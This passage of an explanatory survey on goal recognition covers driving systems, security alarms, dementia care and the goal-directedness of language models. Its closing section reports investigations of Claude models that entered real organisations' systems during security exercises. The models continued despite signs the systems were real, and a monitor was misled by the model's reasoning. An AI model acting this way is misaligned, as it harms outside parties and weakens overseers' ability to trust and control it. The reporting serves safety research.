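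GRIT assumes that every relevant vehicle is visible. *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022) introduces OGRIT, a system that removes this assumption. A tree checks whether the oncoming lane is visible before it checks an oncoming car's speed. If a lorry blocks the view, the tree follows a separate branch, trained on similar cases. OGRIT also uses one tree for each type of goal, such as leaving a roundabout, so it can be applied at a new site without the new trees that GRIT would need.

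The evaluation used recordings from 11 sites. The main comparison covered four of them, where OGRIT was more accurate than GRIT and almost as accurate as a version given the hidden information. A neural network was again the most accurate. OGRIT took 26 milliseconds per inference, compared with 4.9 for GRIT. The solver proved two of three rules, one of which was that hiding the oncoming traffic never makes OGRIT more certain about whether a car will go straight on or turn left.

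A recogniser can also infer hidden objects from what drivers do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Ahmed, Brewitt and colleagues, 2022) describes GOFI, an extension of IGP2. If a car brakes for no visible reason, GOFI raises the probability that an object out of view is blocking it. This reduced collisions in simulation.

### What has happened on public roads

A proof of how a decision tree behaves doesn't show how drivers behave, as a crash in June 2022 illustrates. A driverless car operated by Cruise was turning left across an intersection as another car approached in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise's software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard. The other car left the lane, went straight on and hit the back of the Cruise car.

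Cruise gave its account of the crash in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, under the federal regulation for reporting safety defects. Inferring a right turn from the other car's lane followed the same kind of rule that Brewitt and colleagues had checked in GRIT. A solver could have proved that inference, but the proof would not have prevented the crash. The other car's speed was evidence against a right turn, because it was going about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane and a driver about to turn would normally slow down. The police considered the other driver most at fault.

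Cruise recalled the software on 80 vehicles and concluded that its updated version would have avoided the collision. It reported only one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. That figure does not show how often the software predicted the wrong exit, because most wrong predictions do not end in a crash.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has also had to correct its software's predictions. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, the software could wrongly predict the motion of a vehicle being towed at an angle. The direction a car points usually indicates where its driver is going, but a towed car follows the tow truck.

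In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. An officer directing traffic wants drivers to understand the signals, so reading them is a case of intended recognition, usually the easiest kind of goal recognition.

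These failures occurred in a system with a good overall record. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) gives the company's own figures for more than 170 million driverless miles up to December 2025. Waymo's cars had 82% to 92% fewer crashes than average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, across three categories: crashes that set off an airbag, caused an injury, or caused a serious injury or death. The figures describe the whole system, so they don't show how much of the reduction comes from predicting what other drivers will do.

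Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large learned model that predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates the car's path. A separate program checks the path before the car follows it. The description does not mention a list of possible exits with a probability for each, which IGP2 and GRIT both produce.

### Predicting motion without naming a goal

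Many driving systems forecast where other vehicles will be over the next few seconds without inferring where they are ultimately going. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) calls such forecasts indispensable for proactive decisions such as changing lanes. Anschel and Keren point out that researchers often score a forecaster on only the most accurate of its predicted paths. A forecaster can therefore score well while giving a high probability to the wrong exit.

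Other systems use one network to turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. *PRISM* (2026) summarises the trade-off. Separate modules for perception, prediction and planning are easier to interpret, but errors in one carry over to the next. A single network can learn complex interactions but has traditionally been hard to debug.

*Auto-JEPA* (2026) provides some evidence that a network can learn to account for other vehicles without being trained separately to predict them. Its planner learned only from the future path of its own car. Hiding all moving road users from the planner changed its internal representation of the plan about three times as much as hiding random areas of the same size. The effect was greater for vehicles that mattered to the car's next decisions. But in 29% of more than 15,000 samples, hiding the road users had no more effect than hiding random areas. In some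 of those scenes, the other road users may not have mattered.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. Jeon and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from a driving network's internal activity where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. Before near-collisions, networks that drove well in simulation often formed these predictions too late. When the researchers corrected a wrong prediction inside the network, its planned path usually became safer. The networks also drove worse when other vehicles were removed from the scene, although an emptier road should be easier. These were research models, and the improvement was in the path read from the network, not in actual driving.

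Developers can also add an explicit check on intent to an existing planner. In the main test of *Gating Before Commitment* (2026), a planner without the check left its corridor in all ten replays of one traffic situation. A check for diverging intent corrected the plan in all ten, about 0.24 seconds after the situation began to develop. A check that considered only the path's safety also rejected the plan, but only after the car had committed to it. The replays show that the result is repeatable, but not that the check works in other situations.

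Whether a driverless car needs to infer other drivers' goals explicitly probably depends on how far ahead it has to plan. To brake for a car that is cutting in, it only needs to predict that car's position over the next second or two. Knowing which exit another driver wants helps it enter a roundabout early. Inferring goals explicitly also makes the car's decisions easier to explain afterwards. Brewitt and colleagues note that some laws already give people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, and that regulators may extend this right to driverless cars.

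### Security when hostile goals are rare

In computer security, the recogniser uses records of logins, file access and connections between machines. If an intruder seems to be after customer records, the defenders can cut off the database. If the goal seems to be to disrupt a service, they can move it to spare machines. If the unusual activity comes from an administrator repairing a server, they should not interfere. In a monitored building, the evidence is badge records and camera footage, and the response may be to lock a door, send a guard or offer directions.

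Recognisers such as PHATT can follow several plans at once, which helps when one log mixes an intruder's actions with ordinary work. Intruders pose a more serious difficulty because they do not want to be recognised and may hide actions or perform misleading ones, as the review *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition* notes. The server-attack problems used to test landmark methods and SIPS included no hidden or misleading actions, and programs generated the attacks for a known list of goals. High scores on these problems are therefore weak evidence that a recogniser would work against real intruders.

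Most alarms will be false if the hostile goal is rare enough, even with an accurate record of behaviour. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 who enters a building has a hostile goal, and a certain behaviour is 100 times as likely for that person as for anyone else. The table shows the expected counts among a million visitors.

| | Hostile goal | Harmless goal |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 100 | 999,900 |
| Share who show the behaviour | 50% | 0.5% |
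| Alarms | 50 | about 5,000 |

Only 50 of the 5,050 alarms are correct, so the posterior probability of a hostile goal after an alarm is about 1%. The system also misses half of the hostile visitors. A recogniser that assumed the two goals were equally likely beforehand, as most goal recognition research does, would put the posterior at 99%. Accuracy does not reveal this problem, because a system that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.99% of visitors.

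A second clue that is also 100 times as likely under the hostile goal would raise the posterior to about 50%, but only if the two clues are independent. Often they aren't, because someone who is lost may wander around and also try several locked doors. If the second clue is only three times as likely under the hostile goal once the first is known, the posterior rises to just 3%.

A 1% probability that a visitor is hostile can justify a mild response. If missing a hostile visitor is 1,000 times as bad as asking a needless question at the front desk, staff should ask whenever the probability is above about 0.1%. If missing a hostile visitor is 20 times as bad as wrongly detaining someone, staff should not detain anyone when the probability is below about 5%. Asking may also provide new evidence, although a hostile visitor can lie.

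The people who set these values are usually not the people affected by false alarms. If each check takes ten minutes, the 5,000 harmless visitors lose more than 800 hours in total, while the building's owner gets most of the benefit. False alarms also affect some visitors more than others. The 0.5% in the table is an average, and the figure might be 5% for people who work at night or cannot read the signs. For them, the behaviour is only ten times as likely under the hostile goal, so the probability of that goal after an alarm is about 0.1%, yet they would be stopped ten times as often as the average visitor. In computer security, false alarms lock employees out of their accounts and take up analysts' time, which can make real alarms easier to miss.

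Better goal recognition also makes surveillance more powerful. Anschel and Keren warn that their method for predicting where people are walking could be used to monitor behaviour. They call for consent from the people whose data trains such systems, and for oversight of the programs that act on the results.

### Care for people who lose track of their plans

A monitoring system in the home of someone with dementia could remind her of the next step in a task, or call a carer when something seems wrong. An activity recogniser can turn data from cameras, wearable sensors or tags on objects into labels such as "filling the kettle". The system then has to infer what she is trying to do and whether she is still trying to do it.

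Most recognisers assume that people pursue their goals fairly efficiently until they reach them. Someone with memory problems may fill the kettle, leave the room, then come back and fill it again. A cost-based recogniser would count the repeated step as evidence against making tea, but the person may still want tea and have forgotten filling the kettle. They may also have changed their mind.

Suppose that after filling the kettle, she normally goes on to make tea 70% of the time, forgets about it 20% of the time and decides against it 10% of the time. This time, nothing happens for ten minutes. With invented likelihoods for such a gap, Bayes' rule gives:

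| What happened | Prior | Probability of a ten-minute gap | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is still making tea, but something delayed her | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| She forgot | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| She changed her mind | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.30 |

The gap is strong evidence that she has stopped, but it cannot show whether she forgot or changed her mind. Asking "Would you still like some tea?" works in either case, whereas telling her to switch on the kettle would be wrong if she had changed her mind.

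With medicine, even a correct inference about the goal can lead to harmful help. If a patient reaches for her tablets an hour after taking them, the system may correctly infer that she wants to take her medicine, but prompting her through the remaining steps would help her take a second dose. The system needs a reliable record of what she has taken, and without one it should call a carer instead of prompting her. Frequent unnecessary calls could wear the carer out, but too few calls could leave the family believing that she is safer than she is.

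SIPS allows for poor planning, and the recogniser by Zhu and colleagues allows for forgetfulness, but neither was tested on patients. *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition* adds that the same person may do an activity very differently at different times, and that computers are still far from human performance in unrestricted settings. If someone's condition is getting worse, the habits a recogniser learned from her last year may also be a poor guide to what she does now.

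Such a system is also hard to test on patients, because researchers need to know the true goal to measure accuracy. They can tell a laboratory volunteer to make tea, but a person with dementia at home may be unable to say afterwards what she wanted, and a carer can only infer it from her behaviour. A high score against carers' labels would show that the system agrees with the carers, who may themselves be wrong.

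## Inferring the goals of AI systems

Developers can rerun an AI system from any point and change what it sees to find out why it acted as it did, which nobody can do with a person. They can also examine its internal states. But some assumptions that work for people are unreliable for AI systems. A language model may pursue a goal from its instructions, a different one that it acquired in training, or no lasting goal at all. Its failures can also be unlike human ones. For example, it may get stuck in a loop and repeat an action many times, which an observer could mistake for persistence.

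### Does it have a goal at all?

Most recognisers assume that the actor has a goal and infer which one it is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how strongly the actor's behaviour points to any goal. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does.

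Their measure starts with a supposed goal and predicts the actor's choices by the softmax rule, using whichever β fits best. The score is the improvement over random guessing:

score = average of ln P(action | goal, best β) − ln(1 / number of possible actions)

Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best softmax also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves, and one that moved at random would score 0.

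A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because this measure allows β to be negative. A high score therefore means the cheese helps predict the mouse's movements, but only the sign of β shows whether the mouse approaches or avoids it.

Easy goals give lower scores. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, even perfect actors scored lower for reaching it, because more routes would have ended there by chance. The score stayed high when the program could search for the goal that best predicted the behaviour. The actors always went to the nearest target squares, so a goal narrower than the whole area explained their routes better.

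The score depends on which outcomes the researchers consider, so a low score may just mean that they didn't measure what the actor was trying to affect. Any actor that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so scoring a language model on the text it writes is uninformative. Computing the score also requires running other policies in the same environment, so recordings of the actor are not enough.

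### Lacking a goal or lacking the ability

An actor that performs badly may not be trying, or it may be trying and lack the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's result with what its own abilities should allow:

score = (actual result − random result) / (result its abilities allow − random result)

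In one task, a language model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. Each measurement of a block was typically off by 10%, so the model needed to measure several times. The researchers separately tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy.

Suppose random choices would produce a 15 cm tower, and a model measures well enough that it should build one of 18 cm. If it builds a 17 cm tower, it scores 2/3. If it could measure only well enough to build a 17 cm tower, the same tower would score 1.

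Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. In another task, models had to plan and build two towers of similar height despite random disruptions. None did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high goal-directedness scores, so their mistakes came mostly from limited ability. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

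The score covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may also have taught the models to keep their answers short and finish quickly. A model that measures each block once may be pursuing this second goal, so a low score does not prove that it lacks goals.

### Reading a model's picture of its surroundings

A capable actor may also take a poor action because it has mistaken beliefs about its surroundings. With people, a recogniser has to infer those beliefs from behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues tried to read them from inside a model. They used GPT-OSS-20B, the small OpenAI model that did well in the test of language models as recognisers.

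The model received a text map of a whole grid and moved one square at a time towards a marked goal. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like. The model chose fewer optimal moves on larger grids and on those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from games that keys are worth having. A recogniser with "get the key" among its candidate goals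 could easily mistake that for the model's goal in these runs.

To decode how the model represented the grid, the researchers recorded its internal activity just before it began to reason. They then trained a probe, like those used on driving networks, to predict what was in a square from this activity and the square's coordinates. Applying the probe to every square produced a map. The probe was right about roughly 70% of squares. It usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions, with an average error of less than two squares even on the largest grids, but it often missed walls.

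The researchers could then check whether a poor move on the real grid would have been a good one on the decoded map. For example, if the goal is directly to the model's right but the decoded map shows it one row higher, moving up wastes a step on the real grid but makes sense on the map.

| Grids | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Share of poor moves that were optimal on the map |
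|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97% | 90% | 48% |
| 11 by 11 | 84% | 77% | 74% |
| 15 by 15 | 79% | 79% | 60% |
| Few walls | 95% | 89% | 88% |
| Maze-like | 67% | 66% | 37% |

On average, 58% of the poor moves were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of these moves probably matched the decoded map by chance, especially on open grids, where two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the decoded map, so the map is at best an approximation of what the model used.

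Other probes were used to predict the model's next moves. The best one predicted the first move correctly 42% of the time before the model reasoned and 66% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the model reasoned, the same probe predicted the first five moves correctly 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The model's internal activity therefore contained some information about a plan, but not enough to read the plan reliably.

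Researchers may be able to read a map from a model's internal activity even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether the model uses the map, they have to change that activity and see whether the behaviour changes too. In preliminary tests, changing one layer of the network at the places in the text where researchers had used probes to read the map had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, at other places in the text.

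### Predicting what a system will do somewhere new

Developers often want to know an AI system's goal so that they can predict what it will do in situations they haven't tested. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove limits on such predictions even when the goal is known. They make four main assumptions:

- The actor behaves as if it had a model of causes and effects in the world.
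- It correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watched it.
- It always chooses the decision that it expects to serve its goal best.
- The observer can measure how well each outcome serves that goal and has data on the results of every possible decision.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Of every 100 patients in the data, 40 have a certain blood pressure. Treatment A helps all 40 of them and treatment B helps 20. The AI will now treat patients who take another drug that keeps everyone's blood pressure at that level.

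The data do not show how the other 60 patients would respond after such a change. The AI may expect a treatment to help any number of them, from none to all, so it may expect A to help anywhere from 40 to 100 patients in total and B anywhere from 20 to 80. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice, even though the AI wants to help as many patients as possible.

If 80 of the 100 patients already had that blood pressure, and A helped all 80 while B helped 40, the ranges would be 80 to 100 for A and 40 to 60 for B, so the AI would have to choose A. Observing the AI in more environments can narrow the ranges in the same way. But if the AI knows only that the patients have changed in some way, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much data there is.

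Uncertainty about the goal widens the range further. In the original example, the AI may expect A to help up to 40 fewer patients than B. If the AI has learned a slightly different idea of health, which includes at least 90% of the patients the official measure counts as healthy, the limit rises to 64. If the AI's idea of health has no known connection to the official measure, the limit rises to 100, and past behaviour gives no information about the choice. Bellot and colleagues also show that assumptions about the AI's model of the world can narrow the range, so evidence about its internal workings may help where more observations of the same kind would not.

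### Investigating a real case

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models entered outside organisations' real systems during security exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The exercises mixed signs of simulation with signs of the real world, a situation Anthropic had not tested before releasing the models.

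In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents. The company then thought the models had acted because they believed the real systems were part of the simulation. It inferred this from the models' written reasoning, in which they often described the internet as simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed.

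The September assessment considers several explanations. A model may have made an honest mistake about whether the systems were real. Its reasoning may have been biased towards conclusions that let it continue. It may have been reckless, meaning willing to risk harm to finish the task. Or it may have known that a system was real and believed it had permission to enter.

For the most serious incident, involving Claude Mythos 5, the investigators showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in its reasoning after only 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, which makes a simple mistake a less likely explanation.

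The investigators also edited the records of three incidents and reran each model from a chosen point:

| Model | What the investigators changed | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the systems were real | It said they might be real in 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but continued about as often |
| Mythos 5 | Stated plainly that the target was on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% |
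| Internal research model | Made a real company look fictional | It never stopped within ten actions, compared with 5.5% of unedited reruns |
| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the systems were real | It always stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | Added evidence that the company was real | It acted on the company's system in 67%, compared with 69% without the change |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | It acted on the system in 23%, mostly by reading pages or data |

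These results suggest different explanations for different models. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real, and its behaviour depended more on whether it seemed to have permission. It was still reckless because it almost never checked. The internal research model responded to evidence that a system was real, but it interpreted earlier evidence in a way that let it continue. It always abandoned the task when the investigators gave it a penalty-free way to do so soon after its original target had gone offline. Mythos 5 often continued even after acknowledging that the systems might be real, so Anthropic considers its behaviour both biased and reckless.

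Mythos 5's own recent actions may also partly explain what it did next. When the investigators reminded it which systems were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. A recogniser that assumes a fixed goal might miss this effect.

In all four incidents, Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to avoid oversight. Mythos 5's beliefs are less clear. Its answers about possible harm contradicted one another, and it acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told they were private and 13% otherwise. The investigators also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. For 19% of the actions where the model described its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning, the tool's output indicated that the surroundings were real.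 That output can contain fabrications, so the investigators treat this as weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down.

The reruns also have limits. Most began after the model had spent a long time on the task, and other AI models classified many of the results. The investigators also built new exercises that imitated the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had stated that at least part of the situation was fake. This time the model was right, so the test can't show what the newer models would do if the systems were real.

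A recogniser that trusts an actor's own account can repeat the actor's mistakes. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because it accepted the model's mistaken claim that everything was simulated.

Anthropic found no single cause in the model's training, but it thinks that leaving out some exercises that teach models to respect limits contributed. It has agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigate independently with access to the records and staff. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of serious incidents to establish which "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them.
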